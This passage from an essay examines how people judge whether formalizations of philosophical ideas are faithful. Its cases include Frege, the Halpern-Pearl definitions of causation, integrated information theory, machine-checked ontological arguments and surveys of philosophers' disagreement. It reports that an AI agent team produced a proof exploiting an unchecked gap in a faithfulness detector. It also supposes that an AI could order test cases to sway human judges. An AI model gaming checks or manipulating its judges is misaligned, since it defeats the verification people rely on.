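Repairing the system was harder, and Frege accepted a second faulty formalization just after learning how the first had failed. He blamed Basic Law V and proposed a weaker version in an appendix to the second volume. Cook, in *Diagonalization, the Liar Paradox, and the Inconsistency of the Formal System Presented*, shows that the weaker version doesn't block a different contradiction, a form of the liar paradox, which involves a sentence stating its own falsehood.

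Philosophers also disagree about where the original fault lay. Michael Dummett thought that Frege's mistake was to suppose that there is a totality containing the extension of every concept defined over it. *How Did the Serpent of Inconsistency Enter Frege's Paradise* (2019) argues that Basic Law V was at worst only partly to blame. The contradiction also requires a logic that lets people define a concept by referring to all concepts, including the one they are defining. The definition of "outsider" does this when it refers to "some concept". One could even say that Basic Law V was faithful to the ordinary idea of a collection, and that this idea was itself contradictory. Russell's proof doesn't settle which view is right, but on any of them, Frege's derivations couldn't show that arithmetic is part of logic.

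Most unfaithful definitions are consistent, so they can't be refuted by deriving a contradiction. For example, the definition of knowledge as justified true belief is consistent, and Gettier had to use counterexamples to refute it.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation

Lawyers often want to know whether one particular event caused another, such as whether faulty brakes caused a crash. Philosophers call this actual causation, to distinguish it from general claims like "smoking causes cancer". The usual legal test is whether the crash would have happened but for the faulty brakes.

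A well-known example shows that this test isn't enough. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it instead. Yet Suzy's throw, not Billy's, caused the bottle to shatter.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition in 2001 that gets this right. It applies to a model, which is a list of variables and the equations that determine their values. The model of the bottle has variables for whether each person throws, whether each rock hits, and whether the bottle shatters. Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

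In plain terms, one event is an actual cause of another if it meets three conditions:

1. Both events happened.
2. We can set some of the other variables, perhaps to values they didn't really have, so that the second event happens with the first and doesn't happen without it. The second event must also still happen, given the first, if we put any of the remaining variables back to their actual values.
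3. The cause includes nothing superfluous. Dropping a cigarette may cause a fire, but dropping a cigarette and sneezing doesn't count as a cause.

To test Suzy's throw, we can suppose that Billy doesn't throw. The bottle then shatters if and only if she throws, so her throw is a cause. To test Billy's throw, we can suppose that Suzy doesn't throw, and the bottle then shatters if and only if he throws. But Billy's rock didn't actually hit the bottle, and if we set the variable for whether it hit back to its actual value, the bottle stays whole even though he throws. His throw therefore fails the second condition, and no other choice of variables makes it pass.

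In 2003 Mark Hopkins and Pearl himself found a case that the 2001 definition gets wrong. A prisoner dies if Alice loads Bob's gun and Bob shoots, or if Carol loads and shoots her own gun. (The original uses letters instead of names.) Alice loads Bob's gun, Bob doesn't shoot, and Carol shoots the prisoner dead. Alice's loading obviously didn't cause the death, since nobody fired the gun she loaded. But the definition counts it as a cause, because if Bob had shot and Carol hadn't, the prisoner would have died if and only if Alice had loaded the gun.

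In 2005, Halpern and Pearl changed the second condition to require that the effect also happen if we make only some of the imagined changes. If we stop Carol from shooting but leave Bob as he was, the prisoner lives, so Alice's loading no longer counts as a cause.

More counterexamples followed, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, changed the condition again. We may now hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Billy's rock didn't hit, so we hold that fixed, and without Suzy's throw the bottle stays whole. This version is simpler and does better on several cases in Halpern's paper:

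| Is this a cause? | Ordinary verdict | 2001 | 2005 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice loads a gun that nobody fires, and Carol shoots the prisoner | No | Yes | No | No |
| A bodyguard puts an antidote in coffee that nobody poisoned, and the drinker survives | No | Yes | Yes | Only jointly with the assassin's decision not to use poison |
| Someone votes for B when A beats B and C by 17 votes to 2 to 0, and A wins | No | Yes | Yes | No |
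| A bodyguard adds an antidote, an assassin adds poison only because of this, and the drinker survives | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third case is especially odd because the first two versions give the right answer if C isn't standing. With C in the race, we can imagine that eight of A's supporters vote for C. A then leads C by 9 to 8, and switching a single vote from B to C would produce a tie.

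All three versions fail on the last case. Halpern deals with it by adding a ranking of how normal different situations are. That may work, but someone then has to judge whether the ranking is right.

The 2015 definition has counterexamples too. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) discusses one by Rosenberg and Glymour. A gang leader orders the gang to join in a killing, and they all shoot the victim at once. Any one of the shots would have been enough to kill. Nobody would have shot without the leader's decision, but the victim would still have died if any one of the other members had held back. The definition therefore counts only the leader as a cause, although most people would blame the others too.

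Some verdicts also depend on details that the equations leave out. Halpern discusses a lamp with three switches, each with three positions, which lights up if at least two switches are in the same position. Two switches are down and one is up, and the one that is up seems to have nothing to do with the lamp being on. Now suppose the lamp is instead built to light up if some position is unused. The middle position is unused, and the switch that is up helps keep it unused. With three switches and three positions, the two rules give the same equation, so the basic model is the same in both cases. We can tell them apart only by adding variables for how the lamp works, and a person judging an AI's formalization would have to notice that these were missing.

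Finding faults in these definitions of causation was fairly quick, and much easier than saying in general what causation is. The first fault took two years to find, and readers can judge most of the cases in seconds. But agreement about cases hasn't produced an agreed definition, and Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one. He thinks the best we can do is show that a definition is useful, which is close to Carnap's view of explication.

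New definitions keep appearing. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) gives a more abstract definition that leaves open which imagined changes to allow, the point on which earlier versions disagreed. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) starts instead from the idea that the concept of causation is for helping people learn causal models, but it still requires a definition to give defensible verdicts on the many examples in the literature. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) continues to treat but-for causes as the easiest kind to define.

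Even the language of these definitions is open to question. They are stated in terms of what would happen if someone stepped in and set a variable. Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, argue that people also ask what would have been true if nobody had stepped in. For example, asking whether a student who skipped a revision class and failed would have passed if someone had forced them to attend is different from asking whether they would have passed if they had attended without being forced, perhaps because they were keener.

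The lack of an agreed definition may not matter for a particular question. Halpern proves that any event that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three versions. If the crash wouldn't have happened without the faulty brakes, an AI could use any version and get the same answer. The choice matters when there was a backup, like Billy's rock.

### Phi and the conscious grid

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced integrated information theory in 2004. It starts from properties that Tononi thinks every experience has, such as being a unified whole, and translates them into requirements on physical systems. From these he arrived at a quantity called phi, which the theory equates with the amount of consciousness in a system. The neuroscientist Christof Koch called the theory "the only really promising fundamental theory of consciousness" (quoted in Pautz 2018).

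Phi measures how strongly the parts of a system depend on one another. In the simplified form that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used in 2014, we split the system in two and measure how much the next state of each part depends on the current state of the other. We do this for every split, adjust for parts of unequal size, and find the split where the dependence is weakest. Phi is the dependence across that split.

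In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, Aaronson calculated phi, the theory's measure of consciousness, for a system that does simple arithmetic closely related to the error-correcting codes in DVD players. Large sets of its outputs depend heavily on large sets of its inputs, so it can't be split into parts that depend only weakly on each other. With about 100 trillion elements, the system would have a higher phi than any plausible estimate for a human brain. Aaronson concluded that a high phi can't be sufficient for consciousness.

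Tononi accepted the implication in a reply that Aaronson quotes in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi also offered an even simpler example, a flat square grid of XOR gates, which are basic electronic components that output 1 if an odd number of their inputs are 1. According to the theory, a large enough grid is conscious.

Counting wires roughly explains why the grid's phi is high. A square grid of a million gates has 1,000 on each side, so cutting it in half means cutting about 1,000 wires. Phi therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of gates and has no upper limit. If the same gates form a single row, cutting one wire in the middle splits them, so phi stays tiny. Pruss (2024), in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory*, points out that the grid's phi can be high even if every gate is at 0 and nothing ever changes.

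Aaronson thinks that we can test a theory of consciousness only by checking it against clear cases, such as that people are conscious and rocks aren't. He compares a theory that gets these cases wrong to a new thermometer that shows boiling water as colder than ice. We would throw the thermometer away, because part of what we mean by "hot" is whatever boiling water has more of than ice. Temperature was a good explication partly because it matched our judgments about such cases.

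Tononi replied that common sense also told people that the Sun goes around the Earth. He wanted to test the theory against established facts about the brain. One is that removing the cerebellum hardly affects a person's consciousness, even though it has about 69 billion neurons, over four times as many as the cerebral cortex. The theory can explain this because the cerebellum's modules have few connections with one another.

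Aaronson asked how Tononi knew that the cerebellum wasn't conscious, since it might have experiences that the rest of the brain never learns about. This sounds absurd, but no more so than a conscious grid, and Tononi had told him not to rely on his sense of what is absurd.

People who lose the cerebellum can tell us that they are still conscious, but we can't get any such report from a grid.

Patients' reports are better evidence than hunches about grids, so Tononi had some reason to treat the cerebellum and grids differently. But these reports show only that the cerebellum isn't part of the patient's own consciousness. They can't confirm what the theory implies about systems that never report anything.

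Tononi also tried to make the conscious grid seem less strange. Someone who stares at a blank wall is aware of countless places, each to the left or right of others, near or far. He argued that a grid has the right structure to produce this experience of space. Aaronson answered that a rope looks structured too, yet a row of gates is not conscious according to the theory.

The dispute has continued along much the same lines. Scientific American reported that more than 100 researchers signed a letter in 2023 calling the theory pseudoscience. *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (2025) argues that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. In *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues reply that the theory is testable and describe the dispute as a clash of two paradigms.

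Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, take a position between the two sides. They think a high phi needn't mean a lot of consciousness. On their view, an inactive grid would have an experience of empty space when first assembled, and then no further experiences while it stayed inactive. They call this a minimal form of consciousness, however large the grid, and so a much smaller problem for the theory. But Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, hold that even an experience of pure darkness and silence must be immensely rich. So people who take the theory seriously also seem to disagree about how rich the grid's experience would be.

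Brain measurements don't settle the matter. When researchers stimulate a brain with a magnetic pulse, the electrical response is reliably less varied in deep sleep and under anesthesia, as the theory predicts. But Barrett and colleagues point out that rival theories can explain this too, and that nobody has computed phi for any real physical system.

Aaronson found his example with a short calculation, ten years after Tononi's theory appeared. If Aaronson is right that it reveals a fault in the theory, finding that fault was far easier than working out which systems are conscious, but Tononi denies that it is a fault.

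A counterexample is only as strong as our confidence in the verdict on it, so two people can reason correctly from the same calculation and reach different conclusions. Suppose both give the theory a 60% chance of being true, independently of whether the grid is conscious, and then learn that the theory implies it is. If the first person had given the grid a 1% chance of being conscious, their confidence in the theory should fall to about 1.5%. If the second had given it a 40% chance, their confidence in the theory should fall only to about 38%, and they should now think the grid is probably conscious.

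So testing a definition on cases works only where people dispute the cases less than they dispute the definition. People agree that Alice didn't cause the prisoner's death by loading Bob's gun, which nobody fired, and that agreement was enough to refute a definition by two leading experts. For consciousness, people most want a theory to settle the disputed cases, such as fetuses, coma patients, fish and AI systems. Tononi and Boly conclude that present-day computers would experience nothing even if they could do everything we do. As with the patients on life support, agreement about the clear cases doesn't settle whether Tononi and Boly are right.

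## What happened when computers checked arguments for the existence of God?

The ontological argument tries to prove that God exists by reasoning from the idea of God alone. Philosophers have disputed it for almost a thousand years. More recently, researchers have translated several versions into formal statements, run automated provers on them and argued about whether the translations were faithful. This is probably the closest anyone has come to trying the four-step plan on a famous philosophical question, although people wrote most of the formalizations themselves.

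### Anselm's argument in Prover9

Anselm of Canterbury formulated the first version of the ontological argument in 1078. In modern words, it starts from the claim that we can conceive of something than which nothing greater can be conceived. Suppose this thing exists only in the mind. Then we can conceive of something greater, such as a thing just like it that also exists in reality. But nothing greater than the original thing can be conceived, so the original thing must exist in reality, and it is God.

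In 1991 Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta formalized the argument by hand with three premises:

1. There is a conceivable thing such that nothing conceivable is greater than it.
2. If the greatest conceivable thing doesn't exist in reality, then something conceivable is greater than it.
3. Of any two different things, at least one is greater than the other.

The third premise ensures that only one thing fits the description in the first, so that we can call it "the" greatest conceivable thing.

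Oppenheimer and Zalta then gave the argument to Prover9, a program that searches for proofs. They reported in *A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument* (2011) that it had found a valid proof using only the second premise.

In a 2012 reply, Paweł Garbacz traced this simplification to the translation. Prover9's logic assumes that every name refers to something. Rushby (2013), in *The Ontological Argument in PVS*, shows how this assumption can go wrong. If we introduce *X* as a name for the present King of France, then "*X* = *X*" is true, so something is identical to *X*, and we have proved that there is a King of France. Oppenheimer and Zalta had introduced "God" as a name for the greatest conceivable thing. Prover9's logic therefore guaranteed that there was such a thing, which the first and third premises were supposed to establish.

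Oppenheimer and Zalta (2017), in *A Computational Implementation of the Ontological Argument (Corrected)*, accept that their translation wasn't faithful enough to their own earlier version. When they repaired it, Prover9 needed all three premises. They still defend a one-premise argument, though it isn't the proof that Prover9 found. Their argument uses the rule that if a simple statement about "the *F*" is true, then there is such a thing as the *F*. Suppose the greatest conceivable thing doesn't exist in reality. By the second premise, something is greater than it. By the rule, there is such a thing as the greatest conceivable thing, and nothing conceivable can be greater than that. This is a contradiction, so the greatest conceivable thing exists in reality.

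The proof is valid, but we have no reason to accept its second premise until we believe that something fits the description "the greatest conceivable thing". If nothing fits it, the rule makes it false that something is greater than the greatest conceivable thing, and the second premise is false too. Oppenheimer and Zalta saw this difficulty in 2011. *Artificial Intelligence and in God's Existence* (Vestrucci 2022) quotes them conceding that the simplified argument doesn't demonstrate God's existence unless the second premise has independent support.

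This faithfulness judgment was easier than those most philosophical questions would require. Oppenheimer and Zalta were translating their own exact formal original into another formal language, and they still missed the fault. But the proof didn't use premises they had thought necessary, which was a warning sign. Better software would also have helped. John Rushby used PVS, a system that engineers use to verify software and hardware. It doesn't accept a phrase like "the greatest thing" until the user has proved that exactly one thing fits it.

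### Does the second premise assume the conclusion?

Rushby used PVS to confirm that the argument is valid and to check a more troubling observation by Garbacz. The second premise in Rushby's version is that everything that doesn't exist in reality has something greater than it. With the other two premises, this implies that the greatest thing exists in reality. But we can also derive the second premise from the conclusion.

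Suppose the greatest thing exists in reality. It is then different from anything that doesn't, so by the third premise one of the two is greater than the other. Nothing is greater than the greatest thing, so it must be the greater of the two. Therefore, for anything that doesn't exist in reality, there is something greater.

Rushby (2020), in *A Mechanically Assisted Examination of Vacuity and Question Begging*, turns this into a test. In his strict sense, a premise begs the question if it is equivalent to the conclusion once we accept the other premises. He argues that we can see the problem by rewriting the second premise as "if nothing is greater than a thing, then that thing exists in reality". The argument is then that there is a greatest thing, that any greatest thing exists in reality, and that the greatest thing therefore exists in reality. This no longer depends on what "greatest"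 means, and the same argument would work for the perfect island that Anselm's contemporary Gaunilo used to mock the original.

Two other philosophers, Eder and Ramharter, think it's odd to complain about this, because the premises of any valid argument contain its conclusion. They require only that someone can accept the premises without already recognizing that the conclusion follows. Rushby agrees, but he thinks this conclusion was poorly hidden. He also grants that the original wording gives some reason to believe the premise, which might excuse it. So PVS can prove that the premise and the conclusion are equivalent, but people still have to decide how much that damages the argument.

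The charge of begging the question also depends on what Anselm meant. Eder and Ramharter think he was writing about *something* than which nothing is greater, not *the* thing. On their reading, the argument doesn't need the third premise, and without it we can't derive the second premise from the conclusion. Rushby therefore uses a weaker test to argue that this version begs the question too. In *On Anselm's Ontological Argument in Proslogion II* (2022), Oppenheimer and Zalta compare the two readings with Anselm's text and defend a refined version of their own.

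Rushby's 2013 version replaces the second premise with two others: something exists in reality, and anything that exists in reality is greater than anything that doesn't. He thought this avoided the circularity. The claim about greatness passes his later test, because it doesn't follow from the conclusion, even with the other premises. But "something exists in reality" fails, because it follows from the conclusion and, with the other premises, implies it. That seems harsh, since nearly everyone already believes that something exists. Rushby admits that the original premise is arguably closer to what Anselm wrote, so the more faithful formalization may be the one that makes Anselm's argument look worse.

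### Gödel's axioms

Kurt Gödel sketched a different ontological argument in 1970. It relies on the undefined notion of a positive property. Researchers have most often studied a slightly different version by the logician Dana Scott. In the symbols below, P means "is positive", □ means "necessarily", and ~φ is the property of lacking φ.

| | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom 1 | Either a property or its absence is positive, but not both | ¬Pφ ↔ P~φ |
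| Axiom 2 | Whatever a positive property necessarily implies is positive | Pφ ∧ □∀x(φx → ψx) → Pψ |
| Axiom 3 | Being God-like is positive | PG |
| Axiom 4 | Positive properties are necessarily positive | Pφ → □Pφ |
| Axiom 5 | Necessary existence is positive | P(NE) |
| God-like | Having every positive property | Gx: ∀φ(Pφ → φx) |
| Essence | A property of a thing that necessarily implies all its other properties | φ Ess x: φx ∧ ∀ψ(ψx → □∀y(φy → ψy)) |
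| Necessary existence | Having only essences that something necessarily has | NE(x): ∀φ(φ Ess x → □∃y φy) |

The proof has four steps:

1. It is possible for something to have any given positive property. If nothing could have it, it would necessarily imply every property, including its own absence. By axiom 2 its absence would then be positive, which axiom 1 forbids. So by axiom 3, a God-like being is possible.
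2. Being God-like is the essence of any God-like being. All the being's properties are positive, since otherwise their absence would be positive and the being would lack them. By axiom 4 they are necessarily positive, so any God-like being necessarily has them.
3. By axiom 5, a God-like being has necessary existence. So if there is a God-like being, there is necessarily one.
4. By the first step, some possible world contains a God-like being. By the third, every world that is possible from there contains one too. If our world is possible from there, then a God-like being exists here, and by the third step it exists necessarily.

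In *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence* (2013), Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo used automated provers and proof assistants to check Scott's version and found the proof valid. Logicians usually present the argument in a logic called S5, but the only assumption about possibility that the checked proof needs is the one in the fourth step, that possibility between worlds runs both ways.

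### A contradiction and a collapse

In the same series of experiments, the prover LEO-II found that Gödel's own axioms from 1970 were inconsistent, as *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019) recounts. The fault was in his definition of essence, which required an essence to imply all of a thing's properties but didn't require the thing to have the essence.

This allows a property that nothing could have, such as being different from itself, to count as an essence. Since nothing has it, it trivially implies every property, so it is an essence of everything. For a thing to have necessary existence, something would then have to be different from itself, so nothing could have necessary existence. But necessary existence is positive, and the first step of the proof shows that for each positive property, something could have it.

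Scott's definition adds the missing clause, which removes the contradiction. Gödel had included the clause in an earlier version of his definition, so he may have left it out by mistake.

As with "justified true belief", the fault was a missing condition. Gödel was one of the greatest logicians, and more than forty years passed between his sketch and LEO-II's discovery of the contradiction. But we can now check it in a minute, as we can the one Russell found in Frege's system. Since a program found the contradiction in Gödel's sketch, searching for contradictions seems an easy first test of any formalization an AI proposes.

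Scott's version also implies that every truth is necessary, a surprising result that philosophers call modal collapse. Suppose it is raining in Paris. A God-like being then has the property of existing while it rains in Paris. Its essence necessarily implies all its properties, including this one, and something necessarily has that essence. So it is necessarily raining in Paris.

Jordan Howard Sobel had pointed out before the computer experiments that Gödel's axioms lead to modal collapse, meaning that everything true is necessarily true. The provers quickly confirmed this. Many people see it as the best objection to the argument, since it seems to leave no room for chance or free choice. But Srećko Kovač argues from Gödel's own texts that Gödel intended the result. If he is right, modal collapse isn't evidence that the axioms misrepresent Gödel's view, though it may still be a reason to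 reject that view. *A Simplified Variant of Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2022) presents a simpler version without modal collapse, which Benzmüller found with a proof assistant's help. He leaves it to philosophers and theologians to decide whether this makes the argument more persuasive.

### The 2026 proofs

Benzmüller and Scott had also left some questions open. One was whether we can derive that a God-like being necessarily exists from the premise that it possibly exists, without assuming that possibility runs both ways. Benzmüller gave a talk about these questions in July 2026 and suggested that AI systems might help answer them. Proofs followed within a day, but he didn't circulate them, because he wasn't sure they were proofs in Gödel's logic.

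The trouble came from how Isabelle represents possibility. Benzmüller translates a statement into the set of possible worlds where it is true. A proof can then refer to the property of being in one particular world, which the language of Gödel's argument may be unable to express. Isabelle will accept a proof that applies Gödel's axioms to this property, even if the same proof is impossible in the original language.

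In *Proofs Without Nominals*, Benzmüller (2026) answers the open questions with proofs that avoid such properties. The answer to the question about possibility is yes, and the proof needs no assumption about which worlds are possible from which. He proved every theorem in both Isabelle and Lean. He developed the Lean version and parts of the Isabelle version with Anthropic's Claude, which also helped him draft the article.

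He and Claude also built a detector, a program that reads a finished proof and flags any property the original language can't express. He ran it on the proofs of the 427 facts in the earlier study with Scott, and it certified 313. The other 114 contained technical terms that the automated provers had inserted, and he supplied a clean proof for each. An earlier version of the article reported 403 certified proofs and 24 others, partly because the detector had skipped some of the lemmas the provers left behind.

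Benzmüller says that he corrected the detector several times while writing the article. He made five corrections after an outside reader's reviews, one after a reader named Björn Lindheim sent him a proof, and the rest on his own. Lindheim had produced the proof with a team of AI agents, and it used a forbidden property in a place that the detector didn't check. The separate detectors for Isabelle and Lean both accepted it. The proof refuted Benzmüller's conjecture that nobody could exploit such a gap.

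So getting proofs that Isabelle and Lean would accept was quick. Most of the difficulty was in establishing that they were proofs about the right thing, even though the detector only had to compare one exact language with another. It couldn't test whether either language captured what Gödel meant.

Scott assumed that being God-like is positive, but Gödel derived it from an axiom that combining positive properties gives another positive property. According to a footnote, this holds for "any number of summands". If "any number" includes zero and one, we can prove that a God-like being is possible from this axiom and axiom 1 alone. If it were impossible, combining only the property of being God-like would give a property that nothing could have, so that property would be positive. Combining no properties gives a property that everything has, so that would be positive too. But these two properties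 are negations of each other, and axiom 1 doesn't allow both to be positive.

Benzmüller finds this too easy to be convincing and recommends requiring at least two different properties. He doesn't claim that Gödel had this restriction in mind. Although a proof assistant can't determine what Gödel's footnote meant, it can sometimes show whether the difference affects the argument. In two of the versions Benzmüller studied, the stricter and looser axioms are equivalent given the others, so it doesn't matter which one Gödel meant. In another they aren't equivalent, and the stricter axiom no longer lets us prove that a God-like being is possible.

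### What "greater" and "positive" mean

*Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026) lists some questions that a prover can answer: which axioms an argument uses, whether they are consistent and whether they lead to modal collapse. It also mentions that people still debate whose existence Gödel believed he had proved. The results for the two arguments similarly divide into questions a prover can answer and questions people still debate.

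| Question | Anselm's argument | Gödel's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | Yes | Yes, in Scott's version |
| Are the premises consistent? | Yes | Not in the 1970 sketch, but in Scott's version |
| Can a proof do without some of them? | Not in the repaired translation | It can do without parts of S5 |
| Do they have an unwelcome consequence? | The second premise is equivalent to the conclusion, if we read "the" greatest thing | Every truth is necessary |
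| Do the formal terms mean what people meant? | Disputed | Disputed |
| Are the premises true? | Disputed | Disputed |

Computers can also show that a conclusion doesn't follow. *A Computationally Assisted Reconstruction of an Ontological Argument in Spinoza's The Ethics* (2019) reports that we can't derive "God exists" from the definitions and axioms in the first part of Spinoza's book. A defender of Spinoza can reply that the formalization left out something he took for granted, and the computer can't settle whether it did. In *Mechanized Analysis of Anselm's Modal Ontological Argument*, Rushby (2022) uses a computer to examine a second argument of Anselm's, about necessary existence. He finds that several published formalizations are essentially alike, and that the argument is trivial once we take the axioms about necessity into account.

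Rushby showed that his premises for Anselm's first argument were consistent by finding an interpretation that makes them all true. In this interpretation, the "things" are the whole numbers, smaller numbers are "greater" than larger ones, and the numbers below 4 "exist in reality". The greatest thing is then 0, which exists in reality.

Scott's axioms have an even simpler interpretation. Suppose there is only one possible world, it contains only a pebble, and a property is positive if the pebble has it. All five axioms are true, and the pebble is God-like.

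These interpretations don't show that the premises are false when we read them as Anselm or Gödel did. Rushby points out that formal models of aircraft software also have unintended interpretations. This doesn't worry engineers, because they can check whether the axioms are true of the real aircraft. But the ontological argument is supposed to compel people to believe in God, and we have no comparable way to check whether its premises about greatness are true.

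We can still test the word "positive" on cases. Suppose a property is positive when having it is better than not having it. In an exchange in Inference, the philosopher Graham Oppy objects that Gödel's axioms are then implausible. Being kind implies being either kind or cruel, so if being kind is positive, axiom 2 makes being "kind or cruel" positive too. But Oppy thinks that if kindness is good to have and cruelty is bad to have, "kind or cruel" should be neither. A theist could answer that there is no fact about whether such mixed properties are positive, though that would mean giving up axiom 1 as Scott states it. Or a theist could look for a meaning of "positive" that fits the axioms better. But then someone would have to judge whether a being with every property that is positive in the new sense is what people mean by "God".

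### Recording a debate without settling it

Another project keeps a formal record of these disagreements instead of trying to prove one side right. *Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) introduces Lara, a language in which people or AI agents can write down claims, the arguments for them and the objections. A program first accepts the arguments that face no objection and rejects any arguments they defeat. It then accepts any argument whose objections have all been rejected, and repeats the process until nothing changes. Finally, it labels each claim as justified, defeated, contested or lacking complete support.

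He and Liu tried it on a debate in the philosophy of mathematics, using only assumptions and positions that they attributed to people. Part of the debate ended in unresolved disagreement. In another part, an objection defeated an argument, but a further argument defeated the objection and restored the original argument. If someone encoded the dispute about Anselm's second premise this way, with Rushby's charge and Oppenheimer and Zalta's reply attacking each other, Lara would presumably classify it as contested unless another argument defeated one of the two.

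He and Liu proved most of the theory behind Lara in about 117,000 lines of Lean. But every claim in a Lara file pairs a sentence in ordinary words with a formal statement, and the program doesn't check that the two mean the same thing. It only records who linked them and whether anyone has reviewed the link. In He and Liu's main example, about whether a new method is more accurate than an old one, that record is a line of text giving the author as "alice" and the status as "reviewed".

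## If philosophers disagree about answers, can their judgments of faithfulness be trusted?

Philosophers have argued about free will, God and the mind for more than two thousand years without settling very much. This record leads some people to metaphilosophical skepticism, which is doubt that philosophical methods reliably lead to true answers. A skeptic could argue against the four-step plan like this:

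1. Philosophers' judgment hasn't produced agreement on the large questions, so many of their answers must be wrong.
2. People use the same judgment to decide whether a formal statement is faithful.
3. So they are no more reliable at judging faithfulness than at answering the questions.

If the conclusion is true, the plan is pointless.

### How much philosophers disagree

In 2020 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, invited 7,685 philosophers to take a survey, and 1,785 of them completed it. The table shows how many accepted or leaned toward each answer. Respondents could choose more than one.

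| Question | Most popular answer | Main rivals | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do we have free will? | Yes, even if earlier events determine what we do: 59% | Yes, but only because they don't: 19%. No: 11% | 11% |
| Is there a God? | No: 67% | Yes: 19% | 14% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes: 52% | No: 32% | 16% |
| Which boxes should you take in Newcomb's problem? | Both: 39% | One: 31% | 30% |
| Which kind of ethical theory is right? | Virtue ethics: 37% | Deontology: 32%. Consequentialism: 31% | 18% |
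| A machine destroys your body and builds a copy from new matter. Do you survive? | No: 40% | Yes: 35% | 25% |

These figures limit how reliable the respondents could have been. If there is a right answer to Newcomb's problem, at most 39% of them gave it. On free will, the share could be as high as 59% or as low as 11%, depending on which view is right. Philosophers also seem to change their minds very little. Among people who had taken a similar survey in 2009, support for most views moved by less than two percentage points in eleven years.

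Large questions are often large because people disagree about them, so a survey of today's questions may understate progress. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers therefore looks at old questions. David Hilbert listed 23 problems for mathematicians in 1900, and by Chalmers's count mathematicians had clearly solved around ten and partly solved another seven. Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy* in 1912, and philosophers haven't reached universal agreement on any of the problems in it.

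Chalmers thinks philosophers keep disagreeing because arguments for strong philosophical conclusions nearly always have a premise that opponents can deny without giving up much. People who dislike a conclusion work backwards until they find a premise to reject. Both sides end up with more sophisticated versions of the views they started with.

Chalmers thinks formal methods haven't changed this. Getting from a theorem to an answer about free will or morality takes a further premise connecting the two, and this premise is often about as controversial as the answer. The claim that a formal statement is faithful is such a premise. So Chalmers's account supports a more specific worry for the skeptic than the survey does, that the plan moves the old disagreement into step four.

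But the less reliable philosophers are about answers, the less accurate the judge has to be for the plan to do as well as they do. In the earlier example, 30% of the AI's formalizations are faithful and the judge wrongly rejects a fifth of them. If the judge also accepted 54% of the unfaithful ones, the plan would still give the right answer 39% of the time, even if every unfaithful one led to a wrong answer. At most 39% of philosophers can be right about Newcomb's problem. The disagreement in the survey counts against the plan only if it carries over to judgments of faithfulness.

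### Order effects in professional philosophers

People often test a definition by judging cases, which works badly if their judgments depend on something irrelevant, such as which case they saw first. When psychologists found effects like this in ordinary people, some philosophers replied that experts would do better. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this reply the expertise defense and points out that it is fairly easy to test.

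Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher, and Fiery Cushman, a psychologist, tested it twice. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) they found that order affected philosophers about as much as it affected two comparison groups. They then tried to make the effect go away, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman describe in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each read two stories about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people:

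- In Switch, someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person.
- In Push, someone stops it by pushing a hiker into its path.
- In Drop, someone stops it by pulling a lever that drops a person into its path.

Everyone saw Switch and one of the others, in random order, and rated how good or bad each action was on a seven-point scale. Switch and Push got the same rating from 24% of people when Switch came first and 45% when Push came first. The order effect was not detectably smaller for philosophers. Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, 26% gave their two stories the same rating when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, though there were only 99 of these professors.

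Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, and order affected them just as much. It also made no detectable difference whether philosophers already knew the stories, claimed expertise on them, or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand.

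Wording had an even larger effect. In one scenario, a disease threatens 800 people. One program saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants instead read that 600 people would die under the first program, which seems to describe the same outcome. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers preferred the gamble when the wording mentioned deaths, but only 32% did when it mentioned lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%.

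David Mandel argues that this needn't be irrational. If people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", and "600 will die" as "at least 600 will die", the two descriptions aren't equivalent. This dispute is about faithfulness, because it concerns whether the experimenters' exact numbers capture what the sentences mean. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, the wording should have had the same effect on the second scenario each person read, but preferences there moved toward an even split.

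These results are a problem for simply showing a philosopher an AI's definition and asking for a verdict, because the AI could order and word the test cases to favor its definition. But the experiments used cases where people feel conflicted. Verdicts on Push, which people judged most harshly, moved only from 5.5 to 5.2 when it came second, while verdicts on Switch moved from 3.2 to 4.2. I expect order to matter even less for whether Gettier's Smith knows who will get the job, but these experiments didn't test that.

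Order may also affect whether philosophers accept general principles, which an AI would often use as premises. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers who saw one order, and 46% of those who saw the other, agreed that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. The later study found no real difference (59% and 62%).

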